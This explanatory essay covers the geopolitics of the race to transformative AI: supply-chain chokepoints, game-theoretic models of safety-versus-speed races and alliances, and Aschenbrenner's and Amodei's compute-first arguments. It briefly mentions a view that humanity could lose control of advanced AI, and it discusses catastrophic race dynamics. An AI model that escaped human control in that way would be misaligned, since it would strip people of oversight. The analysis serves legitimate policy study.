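# Coalitions and Resources in the Race to Transformative AI

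## The actors, the inputs and the prize

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments and companies that expect it, or fear that a rival will have it first, compete for the advanced chips, electricity, minerals, factories and skilled people needed to build it. No country has all of these, so each has to decide what to buy and whom to partner with, and can try to stop rivals from getting what they lack. AI forecasters, economists and international relations scholars have written about this competition, and they disagree about the size of the prize and how to win it.

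### The prize

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's (2016) *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It calls AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky added three more concrete tests, and passing any one would probably be enough. AI could be capable of all the work of the scientists who develop another technology that brings about such a transition. It could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Or it could take the form of surveillance or weapons advanced enough to drive the transition. None of the tests requires a humanlike mind, and a system that outperforms people in only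 a few fields could pass.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is far from clear what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would involve. Because of this vagueness, two governments can agree that transformative AI is close and still prepare for different things, one for cheap factory output and the other for weapons.

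Systems already in service add to the expectation. Johannes Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that in tests of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, a cell of 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Defence ministries extrapolate from such results, though a hundredfold reduction in staff on one military task falls far short of an industrial revolution.

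Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. American documents now use nearly the same term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is the one US law already uses for artificial intelligence. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including systems as simple as spam filters. The order changes no statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's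 In A Name?* (2026), but it starts a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition.

A lead is the number of months a rival needs to match the most advanced actor's present capability. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep that position. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to his book, gives his threshold as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

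Bostrom argues that a lead can become a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress is fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that capability had a single scale and doubled every $d$ months. An actor with a lead of $L$ months would then be $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, yearly doubling would make the leader 1.4 times as capable, which the rival might offset with numbers or better tactics, while monthly doubling would make it 64 times as capable. In Bostrom's historical cases, as Grace summarizes them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, so an ordinary lead would be enough if AI progress became fast enough.

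Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the same guide that new technologies usually spread because selling them is profitable, and that even in war, coalitions share them until at most a handful of factions remain. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A project with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredth of that jump, so his argument is weaker for a state or a very large company than for the small group he had in mind.

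*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but think humanity will lose control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. Coming second would be worth almost nothing on the dominance view and could be worth a lot on the replacement view, while on the extinction view even coming first would bring no benefit.

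### The actors

Späth argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the technology, whatever it spends. In his account, those two compete to be first, while other states can obtain AI that is good enough for most purposes without building the best models at home. These other states must choose whom to depend on and on what terms, which he calls managed dependency.

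Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their Chinese competitors. Most are private companies, and their interests can differ from those of their governments. Bostrom expected large powers that foresaw an intelligence explosion to want to monitor such projects or take them over. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a less coercive arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards separating military from civilian AI. A bloc, meaning a group that pools inputs or coordinates policy against outsiders, can thus include companies as well as states.

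Other firms matter because they control chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off. The Dutch firm ASML holds one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC holds another, and three makers of fast memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) share a third. These firms' governments, and sometimes foreign governments, can use the chokepoints too. For example, ASML's machines contain critical American components, which gives the US government a say in where the machines go.

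Middle powers are the advanced or large economies other than the United States and China. This loose category includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which host firms the whole industry needs, as well as countries whose main assets are money, energy or a large market. Taiwan is the most exposed. Späth describes its "Silicon Shield", the idea that TSMC's irreplaceable role would make a Chinese military takeover extremely damaging for China. Every TSMC plant abroad makes a partner country safer but slightly weakens this protection for Taiwan.

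### From mineral to model

The chain begins with minerals, including the rare earth elements used in chips and other electronics. These minerals must be refined, and China has about 90 percent of the refining and processing capacity by Späth's figures, so ore mined in other countries largely passes through Chinese plants. Chip factories also need silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings called photoresists and very pure gases. Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu are major suppliers of wafers and photoresists, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply the gases, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). That paper cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps in chip production, and as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips.

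Nvidia dominates the design of accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, partly because of the software that developers have built around its products. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that factories need to print the finest circuits. Few companies besides TSMC have the plants and accumulated skill to fabricate the chips. Späth puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92 percent, with Samsung making most of the rest, but that estimate comes from a 2021 study. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory from the three memory makers and advanced packaging, mostly done by TSMC, to join the memory to the processor.

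Finished chips go into data centres, which need electricity, cooling and fast networks. A small number of cloud companies, most of them American, run the global platforms. The processing power of these chips and data centres is called compute. Training a model takes compute, data and scarce research talent, and the frontier developers lead that step. The last step, which no single actor dominates, is use in the economy and the armed forces. It needs firms and ministries that can reorganise their work around the system, and it needs more compute, because every query and every running agent consumes some. Späth cites a forecast by the property company JLL that running models, about a quarter of data-centre demand in 2025, will overtake training by 2030.

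One measure of how concentrated these steps are adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market, so a lone supplier scores 10,000 and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives scores of 2,030 for chip-design software, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, which is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores the full 10,000.

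The index is a rough guide to power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), citing the OECD, notes that market shares can understate dependence on a specific input that buyers cannot replace. Market shares also don't show how many years it would take to replace that input. Dependence also runs in several directions. American chip designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories, those factories rely on foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers rely on specialised parts from abroad. Späth thinks these dependencies are uneven, since American leverage over ASML works only because the Netherlands depends on the United States for components and security, whereas China's hold on rare earths has no such condition.

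### Why the order of acquisition matters

Actors have limited time and money, so they have to plan the order in which they acquire the inputs. The order matters because the inputs only work together and some take much longer to obtain than others.

Take the first in its strictest form. If one working data centre requires an amount $a_i$ of each input $i$, and a country holds the amount $x_i$, then the number of data centres it can run is

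$$\min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}, \frac{x_2}{a_2}, \dots, \frac{x_n}{a_n}\right).$$

A country with chips for ten data centres but electricity for four can run only four, and more chips would not help. In practice, a little substitution is possible. Späth reports that Chinese chipmakers combine several older machines to approach the results of newer ones, though less reliably and at a higher cost, which the state can cover. Where such substitution works, a shortage raises costs instead of blocking production, and the dispute depends partly on how often it works.

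Some inputs take much longer to acquire than others, and an actor should start with the slowest. An actor with money can rent computing capacity quickly, provided someone has it to rent. Building a chip factory takes years. Germany's subsidy for a TSMC plant in Dresden dates from 2024, and the plant is due to open in 2027, though TSMC keeps its most advanced processes in Taiwan. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, a start-up that was still working towards mass production of its first 2-nanometre chips when Späth wrote. ASML's monopoly rests on decades of research.

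But some inputs can be converted into others, which complicates the rule. An actor with compute can train models, earn revenue from them and buy more compute. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect a stronger effect, described by Amadori and colleagues. Once AI systems can do most AI research, they would improve their own successors, and might also speed up the design of better chips, easing the shortage of compute. If this is right, an actor that gets compute early can make up its other deficits later, and one that spent those years building power stations and factories has lost. If it is wrong, the early buyer is left with chips that newer generations will soon outperform, while the power stations will run for decades.

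### Two questions and five positions

Every actor therefore has to decide what to secure first and guess how rivals would respond, because a response can undo an otherwise good choice. A supplier may sell its output to someone else or refuse to sell, and rivals may sabotage a data centre before it is finished if it looks like a path to dominance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. He argues that even a groundless fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could motivate a preventive attack. The parties also may not agree on what they are racing towards. The volume's editors prescribed no common definition of a race, and they note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone.

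Five positions answer both questions, and they differ on which input is scarcest, whether anyone can deny it to a rival, whether a lead lasts, and whether blocs stay united.

1. The United States and its allies should secure compute first, keep the best chips from China, and use the resulting lead to set the terms for everyone else.
2. A country should first build up its industry, its energy supply and the wide use of AI, because these will still count after rivals have copied the best model.
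3. Rival powers should deter one another from building superintelligence alone, by making clear that they would disable any project that came close.
4. Middle powers should bargain with the inputs they hold, spread their dependence over several suppliers or pool their resources, since none of them can build the whole chain.
5. The rivals should restrain the race by an agreement they can check, or build the most powerful systems jointly, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would be a disaster for the winner too.

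## How alliances work in a contest with one winner

The five positions rest on guesses about how rivals and partners behave when they expect only one of them can win. Game theorists use race models to study how much safety competitors give up for speed, and alliance models to study when competitors pool their resources. These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't forecast what a government will do.

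### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

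A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ the team does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The three then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth $se$ to it. But in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now runs an additional risk of $\varepsilon$. The team stops cutting corners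 when the two effects balance:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(or $s = 1$ if that fraction exceeds 1). The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals seldom wins, and the extra risk it takes has consequences only if it wins.

How safely teams act depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses a safety level of $s = x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins. If its capability is $\Delta$ above the runner-up's, its safety level can be no higher than $s = \Delta/e$, because beyond that the runner-up would find it worthwhile to try to win by taking fewer precautions. The leader can therefore be more careful the further ahead it is, which is an argument in favor of large leads.

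With $\mu = 1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

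More teams can also make the race safer in one case, when skill matters much more ($\mu = 5$, with enmity at 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Where enmity is high, they also see a case for keeping capabilities secret, though they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They don't address whether the teams would want to merge, and with whom.

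### Why a shared disaster may not deter

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that that model starts with teams already racing and leaves out why anyone would speed up. In their own model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Both countries have the same beliefs about the advantage of being first and the risks of haste.

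If two rival countries think the advantage of accelerating AI development is larger than the risks, both accelerate. They can then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If they think the risks are larger, they may still both accelerate, but mutual restraint also becomes stable, because a country that trusts the other to hold back has no reason to accelerate. On this account, fear of disaster helps to sustain restraint if both countries share it.

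Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a model that first appeared in December 2025. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth $V$ at a cost of $I$. It is safe with probability $\pi$, which grows with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise it costs each player $D$. The player that deploys second gets a share $S$ of the prize. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

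$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the winner takes everything ($S=0$), leading is better than following when $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$. But deployment has a positive expected value only when $V$ exceeds $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

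If $I=1$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $D = 10$, the thresholds are 2 and 12. With a prize of 8, a player expects to lose 2 if it deploys first and 5 if it lets its rival go first, so it deploys despite the expected loss. Doubling $D$ raises the upper threshold to 22 and leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which a player deploys at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

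A player that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, worth $D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$. This reason gets stronger the more the player fears disaster. In the same example, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop the rival from deploying.

The two models disagree because Tan's players each assume that the other will deploy, which Tan defends as the right description of a race already under way. Without that assumption, mutual restraint can be stable, as it can in the RAND model. In the example with a prize of 8, neither player loses anything if neither deploys, and a player that deployed alone would expect to lose 2. Growth in the prize partly supports Tan's view. Once $V$ passes 12, deploying is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a player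 that expects this has a reason to deploy sooner. But the claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant holds only if each player assumes the other will deploy.

Tan proposes two remedies. An authority could require a player to post a large deposit before deployment and forfeit it if the system has no independent safety certificate. Or the players could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, a share of about 45 percent would delay deployment until it benefits the two players combined. But someone would have to enforce that promise on a winner that is assumed to dominate everyone else.

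### Deals between racers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to any number of players and lets any two of them share compute, data or research results. A deal between players $i$ and $j$ raises the values of their AIs, $V_i$ and $V_j$, by half of $(k-1)(V_i + V_j)$ each, where $k > 1$ measures how much their assets gain from being combined. Two laboratories whose systems are worth 1.5 each would be below the deployment threshold of 2 in the example above. A deal with $k = 1.4$ would raise both systems to 2.1, past the threshold. The threshold doesn't change, but the laboratories reach it sooner and with less safety research done, so expected damage rises.

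This is compatible with the advice that teams should merge, because a merger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues removes a competitor without making anyone more capable, whereas Kapelko's partners become more capable and keep competing. A real alliance can do some of both, by pooling chips and ending the rivalry among its members. These two changes push the risk in opposite directions, and the models don't show which effect is larger.

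Kapelko's remedy is a broker that arranges such deals, charges a fee in proportion to the danger each one adds, and spends the money on safety research. The proof that this closes the suicide region assumes that the research does not also speed up the race. Kapelko concedes that much safety research does, and that a broker that cannot avoid funding such research would do harm.

### When pooling pays

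Economists who study alliances usually begin with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its probability of winning. For three actors with resources $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the common form is

$$p_i = \frac{f(y_i)}{f(y_1)+f(y_2)+f(y_3)},$$

where $f$ describes how effective a given amount of resources is. In the simplest version, $f(y) = y$ and the chance of winning equals the share of resources. Suppose actors 1 and 2 ally against actor 3 and, if they win, fight each other for the prize. Actor 1's chance of ending up with it is

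$$\frac{y_1+y_2}{y_1+y_2+y_3}\times\frac{y_1}{y_1+y_2} = \frac{y_1}{y_1+y_2+y_3},$$

exactly what it had without an ally. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of the field, reports that the contest theorist Konrad named this the paradox of alliance formation.

An alliance of this kind is worth forming only if the partners achieve more together than separately, meaning $f(y_1+y_2) > f(y_1)+f(y_2)$. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) showed that with three players and fixed resources, two ally if and only if the contest has such increasing returns. The two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

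In an example by G. Tan and R. Wang, which Bloch reports, the strongest of three players is no longer the most likely to win once the two weaker players ally. The players hold resources of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and each player's effectiveness is the square of its resources. In a three-way fight, they would win 55, 38 and 6 percent of the time. After the two weaker players ally, the chances are 42, 50 and 8 percent.

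International relations scholars say that actors balance when they join others against the strongest actor, bandwagon when they join it, and hedge when they keep ties with both sides.

AI may have increasing returns of this kind, partly because a partner can supply an input that a country lacks. Suppose one country has chips for ten data centres but electricity for only four, and another has electricity for ten but chips for only four. Together they could run fourteen data centres instead of eight. Two countries that both lack electricity would gain nothing by pooling. Whether an alliance brings increasing returns therefore depends on the partners as much as on the technology.

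### Why allies hold back

Skaperdas's players have fixed resources. In Esteban and Sákovics's *Olson vs. Coase* (2002), each player instead decides how much effort to spend, and each additional unit of effort is a greater burden than the last. Allies cannot sign a binding contract about their effort or the prize, so after a joint victory they fight each other for it. Esteban and Sákovics found no distribution of strength among three players at which any two of them both want an alliance. For players of unequal strength, they rely on numerical calculation rather than a general proof.

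In their model, if three equally strong players fight separately over a prize worth 1, the contest is worth 0.22 to each after subtracting the effort they spend. If two of them ally, a joint victory is worth only 0.375 to each, because they still have to fight each other over the prize. Both therefore try less hard, and each leaves some of the work to the other. The alliance wins 46 percent of the time, whereas one or the other of the two would win 67 percent of the time if they fought separately. With the alliance, the contest is worth 0.15 to each ally and 0.41 to the third player.

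In Esteban and Sákovics's model, two equally strong players who place some value on each other's victory still stay apart unless their interests coincide completely. But the same economists had found earlier that alliances can form if the members can reliably split the gains without a fight, at least when the third player is much weaker than the two together.

In Bloch's general model, larger groups put more into the contest if every member can enjoy the prize in full, as with security against a common enemy. An AI lead would be such a prize if it protected every member of a bloc, but not if it let a single member dictate terms. Members who share a prize in this way may still quarrel over costs. Bloch cites Olson and Zeckhauser's finding that the large members of NATO, above all the United States, paid a disproportionate share of the alliance's expenses.

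### The commitment problem

The case for an alliance thus depends heavily on whether its members can believe each other's promises about the prize. A commitment problem occurs when an agreement that would benefit both sides fails because one of them could later break it without being punished. The problem is severe in a contest with one winner, because once the rival is beaten, the winner no longer needs its ally's help against that rival.

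States can make their promises more credible. Bloch describes models in which a government signs a public treaty so that it would lose honour or support at home by breaking it. This makes the government more likely to help its ally, so attackers hesitate. Allies also keep their promises more often than scholars once thought. An early study by Sabrosky concluded that only 27 percent of allies fulfilled their commitments. Leeds and colleagues later checked what each treaty required and under what conditions, and put the figure at nearly 75 percent.

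Applying that figure to AI would be risky because it concerns promises to help in a war, made by states that would still have to deal with one another afterwards. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less to fear from a damaged reputation. Still, the theory may be too pessimistic. Esteban and Sákovics introduce their model with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, which both sides entered knowing that their interests were opposed, but their result gives no reason for two such states to ally.

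Contestants can avoid fighting over the prize if they all join a single agreement. Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, show that such an agreement leaves the contestants better off in total than any division into rival groups, since nobody wastes resources on the contest. But an individual may still do better by leaving. Suppose there are three equal players and a prize of 1, which any group shares equally among its members. By Bloch's formulas, each player gets 1/3 under a universal agreement, but only 1/9 in a three-way fight, after subtracting the resources it uses in the contest. A player that leaves while the other two stay together gets 4/9, because the remaining partners rely on each other's effort and each puts in less. Whether a player leaves therefore depends on what it expects the others to do next.

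### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, actors A, B and C hold 50, 35 and 15 units of resources, and each actor's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its resources. The cubes are 125,000, 42,875 and 3,375, so if everyone competes alone, A wins 73 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 2 percent.

C looks negligible, but its choice of partner decides a great deal. A and C together hold 65 units and beat B with probability

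$$\frac{65^3}{65^3+35^3} = \frac{274{,}625}{317{,}500} \approx 86.5\%.$$

B and C together hold 50 units, which gives them an even chance against A. If C sides with A instead of B, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 86.5 percent and B's falls from 50 to 13.5 percent. A and B would therefore each concede up to 36.5 percentage points of winning chance for C's support. Although C would win only one race in fifty on its own, it can ask for a great deal while it remains uncommitted.

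The trouble is collecting the payment. Suppose A promises C a fifth of the prize. Once B is out of the way, A has 50 units against C's 15 and would win a fight between them 97 percent of the time, so C has no means of holding A to its word. If C expects allies to fight over the prize by the same rule, the final chances are as follows:

| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 25.0% | 2.0% |
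| A with C | 84.2% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| B with C | 50.0% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| A with B | 74.1% | 25.4% | 0.5% |

C prefers to ally with B, the weaker partner, even though that alliance is less likely to win, because C would have a 7 percent chance against B in the final fight and less than 3 percent against A. B also does best with C, so the two ally and A's chance drops from 73 to 50 percent. If A alone could make a binding promise, it could win C over by offering slightly more than 3.6 points. The strongest actor therefore has the most to gain from finding a way to make such promises. Real blocs led by one large member face the same difficulty.

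Now add a probability $d$ that any race ends in disaster for all three. An agreement of all three avoids the race and divides the prize into binding shares $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, which add up to 1. A pair gains nothing by leaving if its combined share is at least what it would expect from racing together against the third actor:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 0.995(1-d), \quad x_A + x_C \ge 0.865(1-d), \quad x_B + x_C \ge 0.500(1-d).$$

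Each share appears twice, so adding the three conditions gives $2 \ge 2.36(1-d)$, or $d \ge 0.15$. If the chance of disaster is below about 15 percent, then no matter how the three divide the prize, some pair will gain by leaving. At the threshold, only one division meets all three conditions: 57.6 percent for A, 26.7 percent for B and 15.7 percent for C. C's share is about eight times its chance of winning alone.

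A might also leave by itself. If B and C would stay together, A would face an even fight and have no reason to leave. If A expects them to split up, it can expect to win 73 percent of the races that don't end in disaster, and no division keeps everyone in the alliance unless $d$ is at least about 19 percent. With three equal players, a deserter instead hopes that the others stay together, because the remaining partners weaken each other by holding back effort. In this case, B and C would pool fixed resources and become stronger.

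The prospect of disaster deters A, B and C from racing because they compare racing with an agreement that prevents the race. It cancelled out for Tan's players, who only compare going first with going second.

### What drives the numbers

The exponent matters most. If chances are proportional to resources themselves, C is worth exactly its 15 units and is indifferent between partners. Any risk of disaster, however small, is then enough for an agreement that no pair wants to leave. Higher exponents make pooling more valuable and the agreement harder to keep:

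| Exponent | Chances of A, B and C alone | Most that A or B would give for C | Risk needed so that no pair gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 35%, 15% | 15 points | none |
| 2 | 63%, 31%, 6% | 27.5 points | 11% |
| 3 | 73%, 25%, 2% | 36.5 points | 15% |

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI. People who expect the largest training run to win everything are implicitly assuming a higher one than people who expect rivals to catch up quickly.

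Actors decide whether to stay in an agreement based on how likely they think a disaster is. If A and C both put the risk at 5 percent, they expect 82 percent of the prize from racing together and will leave any agreement that gives them less, however much B fears a disaster. The relevant risk is that of a race between two blocs, which may be lower than that of a three-way race. In the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity and $\mu = 1$, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 percent.

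The example also makes the strong assumption that resources are fixed. If B and C could each hold back effort, as in the model of Esteban and Sákovics, their alliance would be weaker than its 50 units suggest and might not form at all. The 15 percent threshold also assumes that the shares are binding. Without enforcement, A could sign the agreement, build up in secret and race later from a better position. Some models of a moratorium try to show that self-interest would be enough to prevent this, but in the example, if A did no more than sign, B and C would have the same doubt about A that makes C refuse A's offer of an alliance.

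## The case for securing computing power first and leading an allied bloc

Supporters of this position want the United States to be actor A in the example above, with China as B and the allies as C. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the best-known versions of the argument in 2024. Both think that AI could soon outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and that a country that got such AI well before its rivals could dictate terms to them.

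### Two versions of the argument

Aschenbrenner published his essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later. These systems would accelerate every field of science and technology, giving their owner a decisive strategic advantage. If China got there first, it might establish a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to start a national project, and he regards an all-out race with China as the lucky outcome and an all-out war as the unlucky one. He later founded an investment fund named after the essays, but the debate still centers on the 2024 text. Dubach (2026) was still scoring its forecasts in May 2026, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

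Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, build AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to further competition.

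Amodei has since published two long essays on the subject. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explains why he thinks a democracy has to be first. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons would remove that limit, and autocrats could use the same tools to overpower other countries. Amodei argues that defences, such as drones against drones, would work only for a country with comparable AI. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country that falls behind may never catch up.

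In the same essay, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second among the actors he worries about, and he also lists AI companies, including his own. Aschenbrenner's national project would therefore not satisfy him. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. That essay also developed the entente into a more detailed plan for a coalition with common safety rules, mutual defence and shared chips.

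### Why compute comes first

Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI, by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. One reason is that the computers that train such a model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In June, Amodei imagined 100 million copies, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. If he is right, a country with enough chips can make up for a shortage of researchers, but no number of researchers can quickly fix a shortage of chips. He also expects AI to speed up manufacturing and robotics, which is a reason to put compute before industry as well.

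Another reason is that governments can control chips. Researchers emigrate and publish, and data is easy to copy, but advanced chips come from only a few factories. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The case also depends on timing. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within that time. If powerful AI took fifteen years, China would have time to build its own chips, and an early lead in compute would be worth much less.

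Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree somewhat about know-how. Amodei describes the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. That supports putting compute ahead of talent and data, because every serious competitor would have enough of both. Aschenbrenner thinks research secrets are very valuable. He measures progress in "effective compute", which multiplies physical computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose an American project has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and algorithms that are ten times as efficient. It has a hundredfold advantage, which a single theft of the algorithms would cut to tenfold. By his measure, poor security can therefore take away much of the value of a large stock of chips.

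### The order of moves

For this reason, Aschenbrenner wants the leader to act early to protect its research secrets and its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. In essay abstracts that Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces, he accuses the leading American laboratories of treating security as an afterthought and practically handing their secrets to China. Theft would also undermine safety work, since an American laboratory's precautions achieve little if someone else is running a stolen copy of its model. But a thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the compute it could run only a tenth as many copies, so chip controls limit the damage when security fails.

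The next move is to build data centres and power supplies on friendly territory. Aschenbrenner expects electricity to limit their growth more than money does. He estimates that the United States would have to raise its electricity production by tens of percent, which he thinks it could do at home with natural gas. Location matters because a host government can seize a data centre. Amodei advises caution about building very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, although he accepts that such centres could help democracies compete if companies from democracies control them.

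To slow China down, Amodei would sell it no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. In his June essay, he credits export controls with much of the American lead. He wants Congress to tighten them, and he wants allies to pass similar laws so that a Chinese buyer refused in one country cannot turn to another. Some defenders of chip sales argue that the sales spread American technology and keep China dependent on it. Amodei answers that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales would only help it in the meantime.

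The coalition would then turn its lead into military and economic strength. Its members would jointly produce cyberdefences and AI-powered drones, and share the intelligence that AI collects. Amodei thinks democracies have to match and outclass autocracies militarily, but he would completely ban them from using AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda.

Finally, Amodei's coalition would offer its members benefits, including faster spread of AI through their economies, joint approval of new medicines and help with unemployment that crosses borders. In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and follow common safety rules. Membership would start with like-minded democracies and extend to other countries willing to meet the standards. Amodei also wants to put pressure on countries outside the coalition by making it less and less attractive to stay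 out.

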